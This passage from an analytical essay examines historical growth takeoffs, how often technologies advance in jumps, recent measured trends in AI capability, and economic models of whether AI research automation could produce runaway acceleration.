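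Other accounts give luck an even larger role. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that Europe pulled ahead of China because it escaped the limits of its own land. Aoki (2021), in *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory*, turns this into a model in which manufacturing becomes more productive through practice. At first everyone farms, so nobody gets that practice. A large increase in the supply of land, which the model does not explain, then triggers the takeoff by freeing some people to leave farming, so manufacturing starts to improve. Galor and Weil think American land may instead have helped a takeoff already under way, by supplying grain and taking in migrants after European incomes had begun to rise but before birth rates fell.

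### Bursts of growth that faded

Other places had long periods of growth before England did. The historian Jack Goldstone calls such periods "efflorescences", and examples include ancient Greece and Rome, Song China, the Islamic golden age and the Dutch Republic. All of them eventually faded, and Malthusian population growth is the obvious explanation.

In England, at least, this negative feedback was real but slow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. After a plague, the population took between one and four centuries to recover half of the lost ground. Their model also gives the wage that the economy approaches in the long run:

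log of wage = constant + m / (α × γ)

Here m is productivity growth per decade, α is the importance of land, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With their estimates for pre-industrial England, productivity growth of 3% a decade eventually doubles wages. Wages stay high as long as productivity keeps growing, and fall back gradually over several centuries when it stops.

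Population growth could therefore erase the gains from a burst, but only after something else had stopped productivity from growing. In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the economic historian Anton Howes argues that the gains from every individual improvement run out. Once the best farms have a new tool, the remaining farms gain less from it. A government can't cut tariffs below zero, and a conqueror runs out of land to conquer. Growth continues only if new improvements arrive before the gains from old ones level off.

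This fits what Garfinkel reports about China, where much of the growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops such as early-ripening rice, from draining marshes and terracing hills, and from wider markets. Another commenter attributes the bursts in Rome, the Abbasid caliphate and several Chinese dynasties to political unification, which enlarged markets, a gain that an already unified empire can't repeat.

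Energy also limited growth, because most of it came from the land before coal. Allen's account implies that other high-wage economies lacked England's cheap energy, and the Dutch Republic is a likely example. These explanations are plausible, but they rest mainly on historical narrative because no other burst of growth has a productivity record as good as England's.

An observer in 1750 would have had trouble telling England from the earlier cases. Productivity had been growing by about 2% a decade for 150 years, which a temporary burst could easily match. England then departed from the earlier pattern because the negative feedback weakened while growth was speeding up. Productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold at the pre-industrial value of α, but 19-fold at the 1860 value.

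### The claim that there was no takeoff

Nielsen (2016) argues in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* that there was no break in the trend to explain. If growth is hyperbolic with B = 1, one divided by output falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. Nielsen plotted Maddison's output figures this way. The line for the world was straight from 1000 to 1955 and, if extended, would have reached zero in 1972. Western Europe's was straight from 1500 to 1900 and would have reached zero in 1929. He concludes that the Industrial Revolution had "absolutely no impact" on Western Europe's growth path.

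For Western Europe as a whole, his curve fits surprisingly well. It implies growth of 0.31% a year from 1500 to 1700 and 0.62% from 1700 to 1820, close to the 0.3% and 0.6% that Galor and Weil give. Because the curve is so simple, its fit is some evidence against a sharp break in the region's growth in the eighteenth century.

But Nielsen never fits Britain's data separately. He includes Britain in his total for thirty Western European countries, and the four countries he examines individually are Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Sweden. A break that began in Britain might not show up in either the total or those four countries.

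Nielsen also defines a takeoff very narrowly, counting only a change from stagnation to growth. He needs two separate curves for Africa, and the growth rate rises from 0.15% to 0.66% a year where they meet, in about 1820. He calls this a move "from growth to growth" and records no takeoff. If the African figures are right, most definitions would count this as a transition, because growth rose fourfold within a few decades in an economy that had been doubling about every 450 years. He also looks for stagnation in total output, but in Galor and Weil's theory only income per person stagnates, while total output grows with population.

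The world curve fits less well than it appears to on Nielsen's graphs. It implies growth of 0.31% a year in the seventeenth century and 0.49% from 1700 to 1820, whereas Roodman's series, which also relies on Maddison, shows 0.1% and 0.5%. The growth rate therefore rose about fivefold in Roodman's series, but by little more than half on the curve. This comparison exaggerates the break, because the seventeenth century was unusually bad, with the fall of the Ming dynasty in China. For earlier periods, Nielsen notes that Maddison has no figures between the years 1 and 1000, or between 1000 and 1500.

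### How a local break looks in the world total

In 1700 Britain had about 8 million of the world's 610 million people. Even an overnight change there would have been hard to see in the world total, as a new growth mode is while it is still small. Suppose a country produces 2% of world output and its growth jumps from 0.2% to 2% a year, while the rest of the world stays at 0.2%. World growth rises only to 0.24% at first, then reaches 0.4% after a century and about 0.95% after two. A sudden tenfold jump in one country's growth rate thus produces two centuries of smooth acceleration in world growth. Several such jumps at different dates could still add up to a smooth world curve, as with the regional bursts of early farming.

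The same thing happens within a country. Howes points out that an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was farming. A sudden change in cotton spinning could look gradual in the figures for Britain and even more gradual in those for Europe. So the smoothness of Nielsen's curves is weak evidence against a break in the places and industries where growth began.

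It is not evidence for one either, since a world in which every country accelerated gradually would produce a similar curve. England's record is a better guide. It shows a change that was quick compared with the centuries of near-stagnation before it but slow compared with a human life. That is more abrupt than a smooth model of world output would predict, as Roodman found when output in 1820 was near the top of his predicted range. But a change that began in such a small country can't by itself explain a sudden worldwide switch like the one Yakovenko places around 1693.

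Averaging hides a break in the trend only while the fast-growing part of the world economy is small. If the country in the example had produced 20% of world output instead of 2%, the same change would have raised world growth from 0.2% to 0.56% in the first year.

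## Whether technologies advance in jumps

A sudden improvement in one machine barely changes a country's total output, so finding out how often technologies jump requires looking at them one at a time. People who predict a sudden advance in AI need a reason to think AI is different if large jumps are rare, but not if they are common.

### Ten large jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, from the size of ships to the strength of chess programs. The researchers collected inventions that might have been jumps, such as the cotton gin, then searched for historical data to test whether they were.

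They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose the record for some machine was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 adds 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old pace. That progress took only five years, so the jump is worth 95 years. For exponential trends, they used percentage growth instead. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to fall plainly outside it. Twelve of the 38 trends had a large, robust jump, and ten events accounted for all of these jumps.

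Nuclear weapons are the best-known example of a jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful, doubling roughly every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is another 11 doublings, or more than 5,000 years of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts' own estimate is about 7,000 years.

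The jump disappears if we look at cost. In AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, an early atomic bomb costs about $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT it could replace, while the TNT costs about $10,400 (both in 2014 dollars). Including development costs raises the first figure to $111,000. The comparison understates the cost of conventional bombs because it counts only their TNT, but it gives no sign of a sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that by 1950, however, atomic bombs cost about a tenth as much as firebombing for the same number of deaths.

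Some jumps come from steady progress that passes a threshold. In 1919 Alcock and Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, about four times as fast as the fastest liner. For the speed of carrying military payloads across the Atlantic, this was a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) points out that planes had been getting faster since 1903. They couldn't set a transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they were much faster than ships. Someone who followed the speed and range of planes could have predicted the jump.

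Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the trend we compare it with. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the late 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warship growth had been closer to a hyperbola that would reach infinity in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ships did not stay on the curve. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

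### What the search was likely to find

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share that had a large, robust jump (32%) is a rough upper limit for similar technologies. Missing records can also make gradual progress look like a jump. Two cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, perhaps only because the records of earlier machines are lost. The researchers did not count such cases as robust jumps, but identifying them required judgement.

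Measuring jumps in years also makes them easier to find in slow trends. A technology that improves by 1% a year needs a sudden gain of only about 10% to jump ten years ahead, while one that doubles every year needs a thousandfold gain.

Jumps were also more common in trends that track a feature of a product, such as the height of buildings. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for all others. A determined builder can push one feature to an extreme at the expense of the others, as the *Great Eastern* shows. Jumps in overall usefulness seem to be rarer, which fits Christiano's argument that competition removes sudden gains where a lot of money is at stake.

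*A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Twelve had a big jump, and perhaps four of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That is 8%, a quarter of AI Impacts' share, but the estimate depends on one person's quick reading about each technology.

For economic growth, a lasting change of pace matters more than a jump, but the two often come together. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when they are very cold. The highest temperature at which one worked had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when it jumped by 140 years' worth of progress at that rate. It then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation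 that needs checking. Part of it may be automatic, because the first result on a much steeper trend will often look like a jump from the old one.

### Costs that fall at a steady rate

Studies of production costs show much smoother progress. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used cost data for 62 technologies, covering periods of 10 to 39 years, to compare six forecasting rules. It tested each rule by forecasting later costs using only data from earlier years. Two of the best were Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law did slightly better, but the two were hard to tell apart because production usually grew exponentially.

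In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested a version of Moore's law that allows for random shocks with lasting effects. They made thousands of forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the previous five annual changes. Costs fell by about 39% a year for transistors, about 10% for solar panels and about 2% for milk. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or severely enough to make the forecasts useless.

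This sample is selective in the opposite direction. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The series are also too short to show slow changes over centuries.

The two kinds of study conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A cost curve tracks one technology after it has become a product, while many of AI Impacts' trends track performance at a task, such as crossing the Atlantic, across several technologies. The record for crossing the ocean can jump when planes replace ships, even if planes and ships each improve steadily.

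### How S-curves add up

A new technology often improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. On a graph this looks like an S. If many S-curves overlap, their total can rise steadily, because some technologies speed up while others slow down.

Suppose each generation of a technology eventually performs ten times better than the last, and a new generation starts every ten years. Performance then rises about tenfold per decade, even though every generation levels off. If each gap is instead a fifth shorter than the one before, growth accelerates towards a singularity after 50 years. If the gaps lengthen, growth slows.

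Every technology eventually levels off, but total progress won't necessarily do so. That depends on how quickly new technologies emerge and how much progress each one adds. A steady past trend shows that these two factors have roughly balanced, but that balance may not last.

Overlapping curves also give a smooth result only when their gains are added together, whereas a record depends on the best technology alone. In Grace's example, rockets could improve steadily below the existing altitude record and then make the trend turn sharply when they passed it.

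### Technologies that help make themselves

Machine tools make the parts of better machine tools, engineers use computers to design computer chips, and programmers use software to write software. All three help progress, but they don't necessarily make it accelerate.

If each generation of chips makes designers 20% more productive, but the next generation takes 20% more design work, every generation takes the same time to design. Progress would be slower without this feedback loop, so the steady trend already includes its effect. Extending the trend and then adding extra progress for self-improvement counts the loop twice.

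Chips seem to have followed roughly this pattern. The computers used to design them improved enormously, yet keeping transistor counts doubling on schedule still took the 18-fold rise in researchers that Bloom and colleagues found. Better computers may have kept that rise from being larger, but we can't check this because there is no record of chip development without them.

The evidence is less clear over longer periods. Nagy and colleagues cite research in which information technology as a whole improved super-exponentially, and Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may hold only for about 50 years at a time. The feedback loop could have caused the acceleration, but so could growing research budgets. There is even less evidence for machine tools and software, since neither is among Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies.

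A feedback loop bends a trend upwards only if it gets stronger faster than the work gets harder. A design program that goes from doing a tenth of the work to nine-tenths could have that effect, even if the old program never did. AI's help with AI research would therefore bend the trend only if AI's share of that research rises quickly enough.

### How smooth AI progress has been

Neither of the AI trends in AI Impacts' study had a ten-year jump. The rating of the best chess program rose so steadily that a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out.

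For recent AI models, the broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

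The table compares record-setting models with the later trend. Epoch AI fitted the trend to records up to June 2026, so only the last row tests it.

| Model | Release | Score | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 |

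Fable 5.2's score, which Epoch AI published in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, is about five months ahead of the trend and at the very top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for the next record. Six days later, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's new model had roughly tied it. Two high scores from different companies are a reason to suspect that progress has sped up again, but they are too few to establish a new trend.

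The earlier change of slope is much better established. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. There was also a small jump. In September 2024, the trend for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the trend for other models, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace.

Reasoning models may not fully explain the speed-up in AI progress, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. AI-assisted research also fits poorly as a cause. Popst argues in a comment on the Alignment Forum that the speed-up came at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers.

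METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure with more natural units. It times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, and about every 131 days for models since 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, but the later fall in the doubling time is itself an acceleration.

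The best model could handle tasks that take people about five hours at the end of 2025 and, as Globaia reports, roughly 17 hours in April 2026. Even the faster trend would have given only about 11 hours. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent estimates by up to 20%. The test is therefore least reliable for the long tasks needed to show whether progress is speeding up again.

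Globaia also reports METR's 5 November 2026 assessment that progress at one company, Anthropic, had about doubled. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* attributes it to reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Companies could increase spending on this training very quickly because they started from almost nothing. Once it takes up a large share of their computing budgets, it can grow only as fast as those budgets do. On this account, the recent acceleration is the steep part of one S-curve.

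### Abrupt gains behind a smooth index

Progress on a single task can be far more sudden than progress on Epoch AI's index. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of the hardest group in a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Claude Fable 5, released less than seven months later, solved 88%. Opus 4.5 scored 150 on the index and Fable 5 scored 162.

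One reason is that many tasks require a long series of correct steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model's chance of a mistake at each step halves every year.

| Year | Chance of a mistake per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53% |

The error rate falls at a constant pace, but in three years the model goes from almost always failing to usually succeeding. Other tasks have more or fewer steps, so their sudden gains come at different times. An index that combines the tasks rises smoothly, as the sum of overlapping S-curves does.

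Conversely, a task can stay mostly out of reach while the index climbs. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects and Fable 5 completed 16.1%, although they are only about four points apart on Epoch AI's index. An employer who needs finished projects would notice the gap in completion rates much more than the four points, but also that Fable 5 still failed on about five out of six projects.

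## Whether AI research can feed on itself fast enough to run away

As AI does more of the research on AI, progress should speed up. It could then keep accelerating, or slow down again once the easy improvements run out.

### The condition for runaway growth

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the usual derivation, which starts from Charles Jones's equation. In that equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to L^λ × A^(−β). Here A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work a company gets from each unit of computing power, and L is research labour. When people do the research, L doesn't depend on A. Once AI does all of it, labour equals computing power, C, times efficiency:

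L = C × A

A company with enough computers to run one million AI researchers can run two million if the software becomes twice as efficient. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

yearly change in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is the growth equation with B = λ − β. Better software adds researchers, which contributes λ, but the remaining improvements are harder to find, which subtracts β. Growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β, which means the returns to research, λ/β, are above 1.

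Suppose β is 0.5. If λ is 0.6, then B is 0.1, and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would finish within about 15 times the length of the first. If λ is 0.4, then B is −0.1, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The table shows how many doublings occur in each case, with time measured in initial doubling times.

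| Time | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.9 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 16 | 10 | 7.8 |
| 14 | 40 | 14 | 10 |
| 15 | past the singularity | 15 | 10.5 |

If the first doubling took six months, the three versions would still look much alike after two and a half years. Five years later, one would have reached its singularity and another would be growing at half its original rate.

Automation could speed up progress a great deal even when λ is below β. With λ at 0.4, ten times as much research labour raises the growth rate 2.5-fold. Growth then slows, but the rate halves only after efficiency has doubled ten times.

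In the model, the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays the same. Toby Ord, who wrote the paper, calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

In Jones's equation, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, so dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an estimate of λ/β. If software efficiency doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every two years, λ/β would be about 2. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in 2025, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They found that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, so the ratio is probably above 1.

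Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho were more hesitant in 2024. They found that a ratio above 1 was possible, but their evidence was imperfect and varied between fields, according to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025).

Ho and Parker Whitfill produced newer estimates in 2025 for three subfields of AI research, counting people who published papers as the researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the central estimates of λ/β lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last lies entirely above 1, the level below which the loop fades.

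Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated what the central estimates imply. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so B is 0.39 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently halve the computing power needed to train a model of given ability about every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research and the first doubling took that long, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The same equation reaches its singularity two months later.

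How quickly progress would accelerate is less certain than whether it would. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume that λ cannot exceed 1 because researchers get in one another's way. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the ratio is still 1.4, but progress takes more than two and a half years to become ten times as fast.

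The calculation could also underestimate the speed of progress, because it starts from today's pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, per day. AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. Leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers, so full automation could begin with a large jump in research effort.

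Several biases affect the estimates of λ/β. Software improved while computing power was also growing very fast, and some improvements pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If rising computing power caused part of the improvement in software, λ/β would be lower with a fixed stock of computers. On the other hand, the estimates may be too low because most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and because one genius may be worth more than any number of mediocre researchers. The bias from rising computing power is the more worrying, because the condition for runaway growth assumes that computing power is fixed.

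### Whether experiments need ever more computing power

AI systems doing research would need computing power for their experiments as well as to run at all. If the computing power for experiments doesn't grow, a vast number of these systems could end up waiting for results.

Whether this stops the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing experiments more carefully if σ is above 1, but if it is below 1, thinking and computing power are each of limited use without the other. With σ at 0.5, equal weight on both inputs and computing power held fixed, ten times as much thinking raises total research effort 1.8-fold, and no amount of thinking can more than double it.

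Whitfill and Wu derive a separate condition for runaway growth in each case. Here γ is the weight of computing power in research.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for runaway growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

In the earlier example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, giving computing power a weight of one-third reduces the effective λ to 0.4, which turns acceleration into a slowdown. The last condition is much harder to meet, because it requires ideas to get easier to find. Then even a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

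They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that σ came out at 2.58. On this estimate, limited computing power would not stop the loop.

But larger models also need larger experiments. If a company trains models with a hundred times as much computing power as before, a test at close to full scale also takes a hundred times as much. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-full-scale experiments a company can run. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without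 adding experiments produces no extra progress.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. They consist of only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training, because their only figure came from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That assumption weakens the second version most, since it makes the number of large experiments constant.

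The dispute is over whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Better prediction would solve the problem, because if a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one full-scale run. AI that kept getting better at such predictions could keep loosening the limit. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it improves experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, but accept that these may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

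Tasks that AI cannot do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of each 1% improvement in AI technology. The improvement increases the research AI can do with a given amount of computing power by η%, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The first effect speeds up only the tasks that AI already does, so if the loop relied on it alone, the pace of human work would soon limit research. The second eases that limit by letting AI take over more of the tasks. If μ is 1, every doubling of the technology halves the share of human-only tasks, but if μ is 0.5, halving that share takes a fourfold improvement.

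### Several loops at once

A software loop too weak to run away alone could still be part of a larger loop that does. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155, 2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model a network of research sectors that help one another. Better chips can run more AI researchers, for instance, and those researchers can improve both software and chips. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

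A feedback loop that would fade on its own can grow when combined with another. Suppose that doubling AI labour eventually leads to 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. This loop fades because each round is smaller than the last. Now suppose AI also does 5% of chip research, so that doubling AI labour raises research effort on chips by about 0.05 doublings. Bloom and his colleagues' β of 0.2 for chips implies that each doubling of effort yields roughly five doublings of chip performance, so chips improve by 0.25 doublings. Better software and better chips together add 1.05 doublings of AI labour for each original one, so the combined loop grows.

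In the paper's simulation, the four economists matched their model to trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years. They also found that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. The six years start from full automation of software research, which no company has reached. The simulation is therefore more useful as evidence that modest automation in other sectors can matter a lot than as a forecast of when a singularity would occur.

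The loops also run at different speeds. A company can use better software in its research almost at once, but better chips have to be manufactured first, and new factories take years to build. In a separate piece, Forethought estimates a chance of about 50% that the software loop, the fastest of the three, could sustain acceleration by itself, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

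### How long each round takes

All these equations leave out the time needed to design and train a new system before it can help build its successor. Ord argues that no singularity is possible unless this generation time approaches zero.

As in Roodman's example of reinvestment, a finite number of rounds never adds up to infinity, even if each takes only a minute. A singularity occurs if and only if the rounds shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and capability grows without limit over those rounds.

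| Length of round n, in years | Effect of each round | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability doubles | No |
| 1/n | Capability A is multiplied by 2^A | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | Capability rises by 1/n | Yes, after about 100 years |
| 1/2^n | Capability rises by 1 | Yes, after 1 year |

The second and third rows are Ord's examples. In the second, the gains are enormous, but the lengths of the rounds have no finite sum. In the third, the gains are tiny and get smaller, but the rounds shorten very slightly faster, which is enough to produce a singularity.

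In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described how AI research could speed itself up without limit. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computer speed would become infinite, a singularity. For this to happen, chip factories would have to keep up, and each doubling would have to take no more work than the last.

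Ord thinks generation times will almost certainly stop falling well before they reach zero. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking process could take decades to design, and a better way of training models takes months. AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but the gains are limited if the model itself stays the same. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, though developers can also improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again.

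Once generation time stops falling, growth is exponential if each generation adds a constant percentage and linear if it adds a constant amount. In the earlier example, each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the last and takes nine-tenths as long to build, with the first taking a year. If no generation can take less than a month, the loop reaches that minimum after a little over nine years, when capability is about ten times its original level. Capability then roughly triples every year. At the end of year ten, when it would have become infinite without the minimum, it is about 23 times its original level.

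Ord finds a path of this kind quite plausible for AI. Progress would first grow exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerate while AI shortened each round, then grow exponentially at the much faster pace of machines, and finally level off.

His argument against reaching infinity is convincing, but it does not imply that the change would be mild. The practical question is how short the rounds can get, and he suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

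Growth rates can keep rising without a runaway loop. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the monthly rate kept rising by ten points each month, there would be no singularity.

### How much of the research AI already does

AI companies have started to publish figures on their own use of AI. The table combines Anthropic's figures, as reported by Chan and colleagues and in *RSI Is the New AGI*, with a chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) describes.

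| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code per person at Anthropic | 1 | 8 times as much, 2026 |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | About 1%, early 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| OpenAI's daily spending on AI for its median researcher | Near zero, February 2026 | About $600, late August 2026 |

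At $600 a day, OpenAI would spend about $150,000 on AI for that researcher over 250 working days, which suggests the company finds the help valuable.

None of these figures measures how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Writing code is also only part of the job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a leading model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. If coding once took half of everyone's time, making it instant would at most double the pace.

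Counts of code can mislead in another way, because people ask for more of something when it takes little effort to produce. One guess, in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive, since much of the extra code has very little value. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person. He explains that if people had spent half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work, faster coding could only about double their code output. An eightfold rise therefore means that people now do much less other work for each piece of code, either because they have found better ways of working or because the code matters less.

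Asking staff how much AI helps them is no more reliable. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

Even a reliable figure for staff productivity would not settle how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as staff working about 40 times as fast, and disagrees that so much is needed. It guesses that about five times as fast would be enough, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight.

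This disagreement affects whether the runaway condition is met. If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, the exponent is 0.43 on Redwood's guess, 0.33 in the AI Futures Project's model and 0.19 on Anthropic's estimate. With computing power fixed, this exponent takes the place of λ, so the loop can run away only if β is smaller than the exponent. Extra copies of an AI would probably help less than faster researchers, because copies can duplicate one another's work, which would lower the exponent further.

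### Measuring the speed-up itself

A more direct approach is to measure how fast a company's models improve, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does. METR's staff had unusual access to the company. They spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes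 other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. This guess is consistent with the doubts about counting code, since the amount of code rose eightfold while progress roughly doubled.

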